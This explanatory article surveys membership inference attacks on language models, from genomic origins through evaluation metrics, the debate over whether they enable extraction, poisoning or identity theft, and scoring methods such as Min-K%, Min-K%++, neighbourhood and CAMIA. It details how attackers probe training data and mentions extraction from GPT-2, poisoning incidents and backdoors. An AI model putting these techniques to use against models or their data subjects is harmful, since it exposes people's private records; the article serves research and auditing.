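# Membership inference attacks on large language models, and whether they lead to poisoning and identity theft

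## What membership inference asks and how success is measured

A membership inference attack is an attempt to use a trained machine-learning model's behaviour to work out whether a particular record, such as a hospital note, an email or a chapter of a novel, was in its training data. Whoever runs the attack already has the record or something very close to it. Researchers call a record that was in the training data a member, one that was not a non-member, and the model under examination the target model. Auditors and copyright holders run the same tests as thieves would, and their tests are also called attacks.

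These attacks attract interest largely because they might lead to recovery of confidential text, tampering with training data, or fraud against the people the data describe. How plausible these outcomes are depends a good deal on how much a single yes-or-no answer reveals and how often it is right.

### How a language model scores a text

A large language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it and repeats. The same probabilities can be used to score text that someone else wrote, by running the model on the text and recording the probability it gave to each token that came next.

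Multiplying those probabilities would give the probability of the whole text, but the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to handle reliably. Practitioners therefore add logarithms, as the software company's researchers explain in JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*. The loss of a text of n tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

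loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.18. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model had at each step.

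Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps that lower the loss on batches of training text. Pre-training does this on a vast general corpus, and fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a company's support tickets. If our sentence is in the training data, training lowers its loss directly. Its four probabilities might rise to 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, for a loss of about 0.68. If the sentence is not in the training data, its loss falls only to the extent that it resembles text that is. Membership inference relies on this gap. JetBrains notes that the gap tends to be wider after fine-tuning, because the dataset is small and developers often train on it several times.

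Loss also depends on how predictable a text is regardless of training, which is the main difficulty for these attacks. Almost any model gives a stock legal disclaimer a low loss, while a training document full of serial numbers may keep a high one. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes how attacks that rely on an uncorrected score therefore struggle to separate easy non-members from hard members. Stronger attacks correct for predictability with shadow or reference models, which show how predictable the text is to a model that may never have trained on it.

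### From genomes to models

The question is older than language models and came out of forensic genetics. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, set out to tell whether one person's DNA was present in a sample mixed from many people. They looked at hundreds of thousands of positions where human genomes commonly differ by a single letter. At each position they compared three numbers: Y, the frequency of a variant in the person (0, 0.5 or 1, since people carry two copies); M, its frequency in the mixture; and Pop, its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The measure was

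D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

If the person is absent, the mixture and the reference population are about equally far from Y, and D averages near zero. If the person is present, their DNA has moved M very slightly towards Y, and D tends to be positive. With Y = 1, Pop = 0.30 and M = 0.31, D is 0.01, which is indistinguishable from noise at a single position, but such differences add up across half a million positions. In their laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified everyone who was present, including people who contributed well under 1% of the DNA, and reported no false positives.

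This mattered beyond the crime lab because medical geneticists had been publishing the same kind of averages. A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, and many researchers released the variant frequencies of each group because they assumed that averages would not reveal who was in it. Anyone who had a participant's genome could now check whether that participant was in the disease group. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* recounts that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, responded by restricting access to the frequencies.

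The method was less reliable than it had looked. In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) tried it on people who were in neither of the two groups being compared, a check they found missing from the original work. Of 200 women they had held out of a breast cancer study, the test placed 138 in a group that did not contain them, a false positive rate of 69% at a threshold that should have given 5%. It also flagged all 90 Yoruba genomes they tested. The test was valid only if the positions were independent and the person, the mixture and the reference sample all came from one population. Small departures from either assumption, accumulated over half a million positions, ruined the calibration.

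NIH relaxed the restrictions after a decade. In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), it rated the privacy risk of open summary results as low, with extra protection for studies of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatizing traits. In *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data*, Bu, Wang and Tang (2021) give one argument for relaxing the restrictions, that an attacker first needs the target's genome, and obtaining someone's genome is arguably a worse breach than learning which study they joined. They then built an attack that uses inferred stretches of DNA and doesn't need the target's genome, so the argument does not fully hold for genetics. It does apply to text, because an attacker who can test a medical note against a model usually already has the note.

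Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) presented the first membership inference attack on machine-learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They targeted classifiers, which sort records into categories, including several they built with commercial services from Google and Amazon whose inner workings they could not inspect. They trained an attack model to distinguish how such classifiers respond to training records from how they respond to new ones. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On models of retail purchases, each trained on 10,000 records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. On records of hospital discharges in Texas, its accuracy exceeded 70%.

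Shokri and colleagues also set out to measure only the additional exposure of people whose records were in the training set. They left out what a model reveals about everyone in the population, including people who never gave anyone their data. A useful medical model will reveal some of this because it learns real correlations, such as those between visible traits and a genetic risk, and no developer can prevent that and still have a model that works.

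Sometimes that exposure alone is the harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. If every patient in the training data has the disease, an attacker who shows that a man's record was in the data also shows that he has the disease, even if the attacker's copy of the record contains no diagnosis. Membership discloses whatever the members of the dataset have in common. Membership in a general web crawl therefore discloses very little, since the pages have almost nothing in common except that they were online.

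### The membership game

Researchers define success with a game between a challenger, who builds the model, and an adversary, who attacks it. The version that best suits language models runs as follows.

1. The challenger takes a pool of 2N records, draws N of them at random, and trains the target model on that half.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. Heads, they pick a record from the training half; tails, from the half they left out.
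3. The adversary receives the record and some form of access to the model, but does not see the coin.
4. The adversary answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer is right.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines a similar game in which the challenger draws a fresh training set from a wider distribution. Nearly every attack computes a score for the record and labels it a member if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest attack uses the negative loss as the score, so it labels the record a member when −loss > τ.

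The random draw is the important part. Because chance alone decided which half a record fell into, members and non-members do not differ systematically in date, style or subject, and an adversary who ignores the model wins half the time on average. Any reliable excess over half must come from the model. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic review of such games, express the excess as the adversary's advantage, which for a fair coin is

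advantage = 2 × Pr(correct answer) − 1

Zero means that access to the model added nothing, and 1 is a perfect attack.

Playing the game properly with language models is expensive because each trained model gives only one random split. To do it at scale, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pre-trained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (weights) in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Few groups can afford this, and much of the literature relies on cheaper substitutes whose members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to the model.

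The game also does not specify who picks the record. Salem and colleagues distinguish records drawn at random, which measure the average risk, from records the adversary chooses, which measure the worst case. They also note that the target may be a person who contributed several records, which changes the adversary's odds of success. Average and worst-case risk can differ widely. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a patient-level audit of diagnostic models from June 2026, reports near-perfect attack success on some individual patients in settings where results across all patients were close to guessing.

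### Access, and the neighbouring attacks

An adversary can have three main levels of access to a language model. At the lowest level, the adversary sees only generated text, as any chatbot user does, and has to infer membership from that text. At the next level, the service also returns token probabilities, from which the adversary can compute a loss directly. At the highest level, the adversary has the full weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does, and can examine the model's internal computations as well as its outputs.

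The literature's usual terms match these levels only loosely. "Black-box" covers the lower two, "white-box" means full weights, and "grey-box" covers anything in between. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, complain that some attacks described as black-box assume grey-box knowledge, which in their scheme includes a sample of the training data. An attack's label is therefore a poor guide to what it requires. For instance, the attack that JetBrains proposes requires token probabilities from the fine-tuned model and a copy of the original model from before the fine-tuning, or something comparable. The level of access affects how hard the inference is but, as Salem and colleagues point out, not the consequences once the adversary has the answer.

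Several other attacks sit close to membership inference, and discussions of privacy often run them together:

- Extraction gets a model to output text from its training data, so the attacker ends up with content they may not have had before.
- Attribute inference starts from part of a training record and uses the model to fill in a missing detail, such as a diagnosis.
- Property inference aims at the dataset as a whole, for example the share of its records that come from one demographic group.

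In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, or the model before training ends, so that the finished model misbehaves or leaks information. This requires some influence over the training process, whereas the attacks above only read from a model that already exists. Identity theft means using another person's identifying information to impersonate them, usually for fraud. It is not an attack on a model, and it requires information good enough to convince a bank or an employer.

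### Hits, false alarms and base rates

An attack that flags every example scoring above a threshold is measured by two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the attack's performance in a single number. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

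AUC is convenient for comparing models. Hayes and colleagues use it as their main measure because they find true positive rates across a wide range of false positive rates hard to display. In one experiment, it gave them a clear enough measure of how much a second pass through the data added to average leakage. They trained a model of 44 million parameters once through a dataset, then trained the same architecture twice through half of that dataset, so that the total amount of text processed stayed the same. The AUC of their attack rose from 0.620 with one pass to 0.744 with two.

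Average measures such as accuracy and AUC are much less useful for drawing conclusions about a single record. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, and A's AUC would be barely above 0.5, yet A exposes some people completely while B is worthless. Averages can also reward an attack for recognizing non-members rather than members. When Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly labelled every image a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%,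 it found no members.

They therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and this practice is now widely adopted. An author accusing a company of training on her book needs to know how often the test flags books the company never used. A criminal choosing whom to pursue also wants few false positives, to avoid wasted effort. Most of the AUC comes from how well the attack ranks records in the middle of the range, which is of little use to either of them.

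Even a low false positive rate can mislead, because the game's fair coin makes half of all candidates members and the world seldom does. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of an epidemic in which the training set is the list of patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. They propose reporting the positive predictive value, the share of flagged records that really are members. If a fraction p of the candidates are members, then

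share of flags that are right = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Take an attack with a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 1%, which would be a strong result. Run it on 100,000 candidates of whom 100 are members. It flags 83 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 non-members, which is 999 people. Of the 1,082 flags, about 8% are right. Now run the identical attack on a pool in which half the candidates are members:

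| | 100 members in 100,000 | 50,000 members in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 83 | 41,500 |
| Non-members flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 8% | about 99% |

The attack is no better in the right-hand column. In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 83, so a record that was very unlikely to be a member is still unlikely to be one after it is flagged. For nine flags in ten to be right in the first pool, with the TPR still at 83%, the FPR would have to fall to about one in 11,000. In practice, a threshold that strict would also miss many members.

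Braun and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about genomes in 2009. They calculated that even an attacker who already knew there was a one-in-three chance that someone had participated would need a test with a 99% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate to be 90% sure. The result therefore depends heavily on what the person running the test knows beforehand. A publisher whose server logs show that a developer's crawler downloaded its archive is near the right-hand column of the table, while somebody who tries a list of names against a hospital's chatbot is in the left-hand column or further left.

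## Three views of the danger

Specialists tend to take one of three views of membership inference. Some treat it as an early step towards more damaging attacks. Others think its signal is too weak to build an attack on, at least against large pre-trained models. A third group values it mainly as a way for outsiders to check what a developer trained on. Researchers at JetBrains hold parts of all three views. They think people greatly underestimate the privacy risk, especially for fine-tuned models, but they accept that models pre-trained on large datasets are not very susceptible. Their example of the technique in use is a copyright audit.

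### A step towards worse attacks

The most worried writers begin with how a membership test could help an attacker who has no training text yet. A language model asked for a private email may well write one, complete with a name and phone number, but it invents most of what it writes. A membership test could pick out the few passages that the model is repeating from its training data. In this sense, Vassilev and colleagues call membership inference a "building block" for data extraction. They cite an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which researchers prompted the model with many different openings, then used membership inference to decide which of the passages it produced came from the training set.

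*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which introduces JetBrains' attack, argues that a better membership test should improve the extraction of training text. The test's false positive rate determines how much invented text is mistaken for genuine training passages. Because JetBrains' attack does well at low false positive rates, the paper suggests that using it in existing extraction methods could recover substantially more training text.

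Some corporate guidance warns of dangers beyond recovered text. IBM's *Membership inference attack risk for AI*, an entry in the company's atlas of AI risks, says that finding out what data went into a model may give competitors "the opportunity to replicate the model or tamper with it". The entry doesn't explain how, but a rival who worked out a developer's sources could collect the same data, and a saboteur who knew which websites the developer collects from would know where to plant malicious text to get it into the next model's training data. JetBrains likewise lists a chance to tamper with the model among attackers' possible motives, along with sensitive information and competitive advantage.

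The American non-profit MITRE lists *Infer Training Data Membership* in ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry warns that the technique can cause a model to leak personal information or protected intellectual property, and MITRE files it under exfiltration, the category for getting data out. AATMF, an attack catalogue with no official standing, states the link more directly, saying that confirmed membership "enables" extraction by identifying which sequences an attacker can extract, and helps with attribute inference by confirming whose data the model learned from. *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, by Song, Zhang and colleagues, warns that a successful attack could expose patients' records in a healthcare model, confidential corporate documents or proprietary code.

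NIST's taxonomy also mentions identity theft, but in a footnote to a sentence about model extraction, an attack that steals information about the model itself, such as its architecture or weights. In the footnote, "privacy violation" means the loss of confidential information about a model. If such a leak leads to further violations for individuals, such as identity theft or the extraction of sensitive data, it may also count as a cybersecurity-related privacy event. The footnote does not say that membership inference causes identity theft. Vassilev and colleagues do describe model extraction as often "a step toward other attacks", because an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger ones. On that account, membership inference could just as well come after the theft of a model as before it.

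### A signal too weak to build on

Sceptics point to the size of the corpus used to pre-train large models and the few passes developers make over it. JetBrains attributes the low memorization of pre-trained models to these two facts. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a 1,000-token article is one part in ten billion, so it has very little influence on the finished weights. A text used only once in training leads to one small adjustment in its favour, and the rest of training keeps changing the same weights.

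The line between seen and unseen text is also blurred. Suppose forty news sites carry the same press release with slight edits, and a developer's crawler collects thirty-nine of the versions. The fortieth is a non-member because its exact text was not in the training data, but the model will predict it almost as well as the others. A test that flags it as a member is wrong under the rules of the membership game, even though the model did learn what the page contains. Quotations, boilerplate and common phrases cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Even Song and colleagues, who present their own attack as evidence of a critical vulnerability, cite Duan and colleagues (2024) on this blurring in short texts and concede that many earlier methods do not pose a substantial threat to large pre-trained models.

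On this view, if membership inference is unreliable, so is any attack that depends on it. For example, an attacker might use a membership test to sort the genuine emails a model generates from the invented ones. If one generated email in a hundred is genuine and the test does no better than guessing, about one in a hundred of the emails it flags will be genuine too, so the attacker gains nothing by running it.

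Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, make a broader version of the case, about classifiers rather than language models. They ask four things of an attack:

- The target model must not overfit, which they define as scoring over 10 percentage points better on its training data than on new data.
- It must be within 5% of the best available accuracy, since nobody is likely to deploy a much worse one.
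- At least 95% of the attack's "member" verdicts must be right when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The attack must be affordable, which they take to rule out training several extra models.

They applied these conditions to 13 influential attacks, in 61 attack-dataset pairings, and no attack met all four. Only 16 of the pairings met the reliability condition. One of Shokri and colleagues' image-classifier results shows why so few did. When half the candidates were members, 97% of its "member" verdicts were right, but only 78% would be right if one candidate in ten were a member. More recent attacks were more reliable but needed more computation or found fewer members. For example, Carlini and colleagues' strongest attack needed between 32 and 256 extra models and, at its most cautious setting, found about 2% of the members of one image dataset.

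Jebreel and colleagues also describe what they call a membership paradox. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, sex and postcode and hopes to learn his diagnosis from a model of hospital records. If the hospital trained the model on a sample of its patients, a matching record could belong to someone else with the same details, so the man can plausibly deny that it is his. If it trained on every patient, he cannot deny it, but everyone already knew he was in the data, so the attack reveals nothing new. This argument concerns records with a few known fields, whereas a long email or medical note is much closer to unique. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that the threat does not justify defences that make models less accurate, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result.

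### An instrument for auditors

People also use membership inference to audit models. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her books usually cannot inspect the training data, so she has to rely on the model's behaviour. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes membership inference as a useful tool for detecting possible copyright infringement and auditing data leakage. Its method needs only the model's text output. The auditor gives the model the opening of a passage, collects several continuations, and checks how much of the real passage reappears in them. The copyright audit that JetBrains cites used membership inference to look for one company's copyrighted books in OpenAI's training data.

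Auditors have some advantages over thieves. They often have other grounds for suspicion, which improves the odds that a positive result is correct. A publisher can test thousands of articles at once, and Song and colleagues point to work that pools the scores of many documents to judge a whole dataset, which is easier than judging one page. Developers who audit their own models can do better still. Vassilev and colleagues explain that developers can insert canaries, which are made-up, easily recognized records, into the training data and then measure how strongly the finished model reveals them. The developer knows exactly which canaries were included, so their membership is not in dispute. The French data protection authority CNIL and its partners also include membership inference in an audit library, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*.

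But an auditor needs a reliable signal as much as a thief does. The n-gram paper found newer models such as GPT-4o more resistant to membership inference, and described this as a possible trend towards better privacy. For the novelist, that resistance makes a negative result weaker evidence that the company didn't use her book. The company can also challenge a positive result by replying that the model learned her sentences from reviews and quotations. Ivan Habernal, a professor at the German research centre RC Trust, said in a keynote in Darmstadt in October 2026 that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about what the model was trained on. RC Trust reported his remarks in *When language models remember too much*, published on 4 November.

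Someone could also rig the test by altering the training data. One proposed remedy for the blurred line between members and non-members is to also count as members any texts with nearly the same meaning as a training text. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests remain unreliable under this looser definition, because tampering with the data can make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen text. In the paper's experiments, such tampering pushed existing tests well below random guessing. The paper also proves that a more accurate test is less robust to this kind of poisoning. A court weighing a membership result would therefore want to know who controlled the data.

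### The stepping-stone argument, claim by claim

The argument that membership inference leads to worse attacks combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. An attacker who detects that a text was in the training data might go on to recover the text or to poison a model, and identity theft might follow from the recovered text or from detection alone. Criminals can poison models and steal identities without running a membership test, so showing that the test helps requires comparing an attacker who uses it with an equally capable attacker who skips it.

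1. Attackers can detect membership. Good evidence would be a high true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, on a model that people actually use, with chance alone deciding which texts were members. The attack would also have to be one that a real attacker could afford. The claim fails for a type of model if attacks on it do no better than a blind baseline, a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone without querying the model. Pre-trained and fine-tuned models need separate evidence, since the answer may differ.

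2. Detection leads to the text. An attacker must have a text in order to test it, so this works only if the model itself supplies the candidates, as in the attack on GPT-2. A fair trial would run the same extraction attempt with and without the membership test, and count how much genuine text each attacker recovers that they did not have before. If the two totals are about equal, the test is not a building block in any useful sense. AATMF's wording calls for one more check, on whether the members that a test flags are easier to extract than those it misses.

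3. Detection helps a poisoner. A poisoner has to act before training ends, so a test on a finished model is useful only if the developer trains again. An experiment could give two poisoners the same budget and the same access to the next round of training, and let only one of them test the current model first. The claim gains support if that poisoner does more damage, or the same damage more cheaply. It loses support if public information about the developer's sources serves the other one just as well.

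4. Detection helps an identity thief. To impersonate someone, a thief needs details such as a date of birth or an account number, and a membership test returns only a yes or no about a record the thief already has. A fraud case would support the claim if the answer supplied something the record lacked, or led the thief to a victim they would otherwise have passed over. So would a case in which the thief used details from extracted text that a membership test had helped to identify. Evidence that someone used a membership result for blackmail would show a serious harm, but a different one. If the thief could do as well with the record alone, the claim is wrong.

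5. Defences do not stop it. Taken literally, this is false, because differential privacy sets an upper bound on the success of any membership inference attack, as Vassilev and colleagues note. They also note that organizations often choose loose privacy settings to keep their results useful, and a loose bound may rule out very little. The claim worth testing is that attacks still work against the protections developers actually use. An attack that succeeded against a well-defended model would confirm it, and a defence that reduced attacks to guesswork at a tolerable cost would refute it. Defenders also don't have to prevent detection, since blocking any step that a branch depends on is enough to stop that branch.

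### The search for a real case

Searches of news coverage and security catalogues up to early December 2026 found no documented case in which someone ran a membership test on a deployed language model and then, for criminal ends, recovered confidential text, poisoned a model or stole an identity. JetBrains' researchers write that there are not yet many examples of membership inference on language models in real-world use, and the copyright audit they describe is itself research. News reports are mostly about studies. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026), for instance, reports, based on a research paper, that people whose data trained medical models may be at risk of identification in cyber-attacks.

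Since September 2025, MITRE's catalogue has graded each technique by the evidence for its use, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. In the catalogue's data from July 2026, MITRE rates membership inference only as "Feasible", but training data poisoning and model extraction as "Realized". Attackers have therefore already used some of the techniques that membership inference supposedly leads to, while the catalogue records no real incident involving membership inference itself.

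Known poisoning incidents fit this pattern, including three that Vassilev and colleagues describe. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to a malware-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. In each case, the attackers relied on the system continuing to learn from material that outsiders could send it. The accounts mention no membership test, and it is hard to see how one would have helped the attackers.

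The lack of cases is weaker evidence about membership inference itself than about the fraud and sabotage that supposedly follow from it. A membership test can look like ordinary use of a chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the test on their own computer, where the developer can't see it. Fraud and sabotage are more likely to be discovered because victims may notice and investigate, although an investigator could still miss a membership test that came before the crime.

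Laboratory research offers only limited help because, as Sotomango, Zhioua and colleagues (2026) observe, studies typically evaluate privacy attacks on language models in isolation. Their own study compared four attacks within one framework: membership inference, attribute inference, data extraction and backdoor attacks, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. Membership inference depended strongly on the dataset and the attacker's strategy, while extraction became more successful as models grew larger. A model vulnerable to membership inference may therefore resist the attack that is supposed to follow, and finding out requires an experiment that runs the two in sequence.

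## How attacks compute a membership score

A text's loss depends on how predictable the text is, as well as on whether the model was trained on it, so most attacks compare the loss with the text's compressed size, the model's loss on altered copies of the text, or other models' losses on the same text.

### Loss and compressed size

The plain loss threshold, which Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same cut-off to every text. The attacker needs the token probabilities from a single run of the model. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the threshold can miss training passages that switch between languages and flag unseen passages full of repetition.

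The researchers who extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021 tried several corrections for this. One of them divides the loss by the text's compressed size:

zlib score = loss(x) / zlib(x)

Here zlib(x) is the size of the text x after compression with zlib, a common program that shortens files by replacing repeated strings with short references. A low score suggests membership because the model predicts the text better than its complexity would suggest, as *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) explains. For example, two pages of equal length might both have a loss of 1.5. One repeats the same notice many times and compresses to 400 bytes, while the other is ordinary prose and compresses to 2,000. The repeated notice scores 0.00375 and the prose scores 0.00075, so the prose looks more like a member. The attack takes almost no extra computation, but zlib detects only literal repetition. A sentence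 such as "Paris is the capital of France" hardly compresses, although every model predicts it easily. Compressed size also grows with text length while average loss does not, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length.

Another correction compares the loss of a text with the loss of the same text in lower case, on the assumption that a model that has memorized a passage has also memorized its capitalization. Neither correction is reliably better than the plain loss. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tested all three scores on five pre-trained models and found an average AUC of 0.67 for the plain loss, 0.65 for the zlib score and 0.61 for the lower-case comparison.

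### Min-K% and the worst-predicted tokens

Shi and colleagues had a different idea. An unseen text, they supposed, is likely to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a training text is less likely to. Their attack, Min-K%, discards the well-predicted tokens and averages over the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over the E least probable tokens

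The expression p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. A higher score (closer to zero) suggests membership. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the ten tokens of "Marta paid the ferryman with two silver buttons."

| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| paid | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 |
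| man | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| two | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| silver | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| buttons | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 2.39. For Min-K% with K at 20, the attacker averages the log-probabilities of the two least probable tokens, "buttons" and "ferry", which gives about −4.95.

Now suppose the developer trains the model on this sentence, and the probability of "buttons" rises to 0.05 and that of "ferry" to 0.04 while the others stay the same. The loss falls to 2.03. The two least probable tokens are now "Marta" and "ferry", and the Min-K% score rises to −3.57. Min-K% changes by 1.39 and the loss by only 0.37, because Min-K% averages over two tokens while the loss averages over all ten, eight of which didn't change. The larger change doesn't guarantee a better test, since an average over two tokens also varies more from one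 text to the next than an average over ten.

Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on a validation set and used 20, which worked best, in all their experiments. In their test set, WikiMIA, the members come from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and the non-members from articles on events after the start of 2023, so the two groups also differ in date. The average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the loss. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier.

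*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text as training data when it is made up of common words. Such text has few improbable tokens. Min-K% can also miss difficult training text, whose tokens may remain improbable throughout.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, try to fix both problems by comparing each token with the alternatives the model considered at the same position. The score for one token is

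(log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) − μ) / σ

where x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before xₜ. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe the log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at that position, weighted by how probable the model considers each. The attacker then averages the lowest K% of these scores, as before.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ten-token vocabulary and two predictions, each of which gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2. Min-K% scores the token the same in both cases. In the first case, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the most probable one, and its Min-K%++ score is +2.0. In the second, another token has a probability of 0.72 and the other eight have 0.01 each, and the actual token's Min-K%++ score is about −0.57.

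Min-K%++ is based on a theoretical argument. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to turn training examples into local peaks, meaning that the model gives them a higher probability than it gives slightly different versions. The argument strictly concerns continuous data. They checked it on an image generator by altering single pixels of its training images, then assumed that something similar holds for tokens. On WikiMIA, Min-K%++ raised the average AUC by 0.06 to 0.11 over Min-K%. On MIMIR, a harder benchmark, it did about as well as a method that needs a second model. It adds almost no computation, but the attacker must see the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* notes that closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide this.

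Newer variants mostly change which tokens count toward the score and what those tokens are compared with. *Gap-K%* (2026) measures how much less probable the actual token is than the model's top prediction, using windows of three or six neighbouring tokens. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* concentrates on tokens the model is unsure of. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* concentrates on tokens the model fails to predict, mainly in fine-tuned models.

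### Altered copies of the text

Another way to judge whether a loss is surprisingly low is to change the text slightly and see how much the loss rises. In the neighbourhood attack, which Justus Mattern and colleagues introduced in 2023, a second model that specializes in filling in blanks replaces a few words with plausible substitutes. The attacker makes many such copies, called neighbours, and computes

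neighbourhood score = loss(x) − average loss of the neighbours

Suppose Marta's sentence has a loss of 2.03, and copies in which she pays with "brass" buttons or "three" buttons have an average loss of 2.45. The score is the difference, −0.42. If the sentence were just easy to predict, the copies would probably have a similar loss, and the score would be near zero. Comparing the sentence with its copies therefore corrects for difficulty without a reference model. Famous quotations remain a problem, because changing a word of a well-known line raises the loss sharply even if the document being tested was never in the training data.

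Chang and colleagues object that this method can take hundreds of queries for each text. Wu and Cao add that it is hard to keep the alterations consistent. A substitute that changes the meaning a great deal will raise the loss more than one that barely changes it, regardless of what the model trained on. They describe a later attack that measures the change in meaning and feeds it, along with the change in the model's output, to a neural network. But the attacker needs a sample of the real training data to train that network.

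### The context of each token

All the scores so far reduce a text to one average, sometimes over a subset of its tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that a low loss means different things at different places in a text. Brave, the browser company where most of the team worked, gives the example of the word "Potter" in its account of the research, *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*. After several mentions of Harry Potter, a model can predict "Potter" after "Harry" by repeating the earlier text. When "Harry" is the only word so far, a confident prediction of "Potter" has to come from training. Even then, the model could have learned it from any of a great many pages about Harry Potter, so the example shows how to discount repetition better than it shows how to identify one document.

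Their attack, CAMIA (context-aware membership inference attack), computes several signals from the sequence of token losses:

- Token diversity is the number of different tokens in the text divided by the total number. CAMIA divides the loss by it, so a text in which half the tokens are repeats has its loss doubled. On code from GitHub, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, this raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 45.9% to 69.8%.
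- The cut-off loss is the average over the early part of the text only. Over the first 100 tokens, members had visibly lower losses than non-members. Over the last 100, the two groups largely overlapped, presumably because by then the context had made both kinds of text easy.
- The slope comes from fitting a straight line to the losses in order. In one pair of web texts, the loss fell by 0.016 per token for the member and by 0.001 for the non-member.

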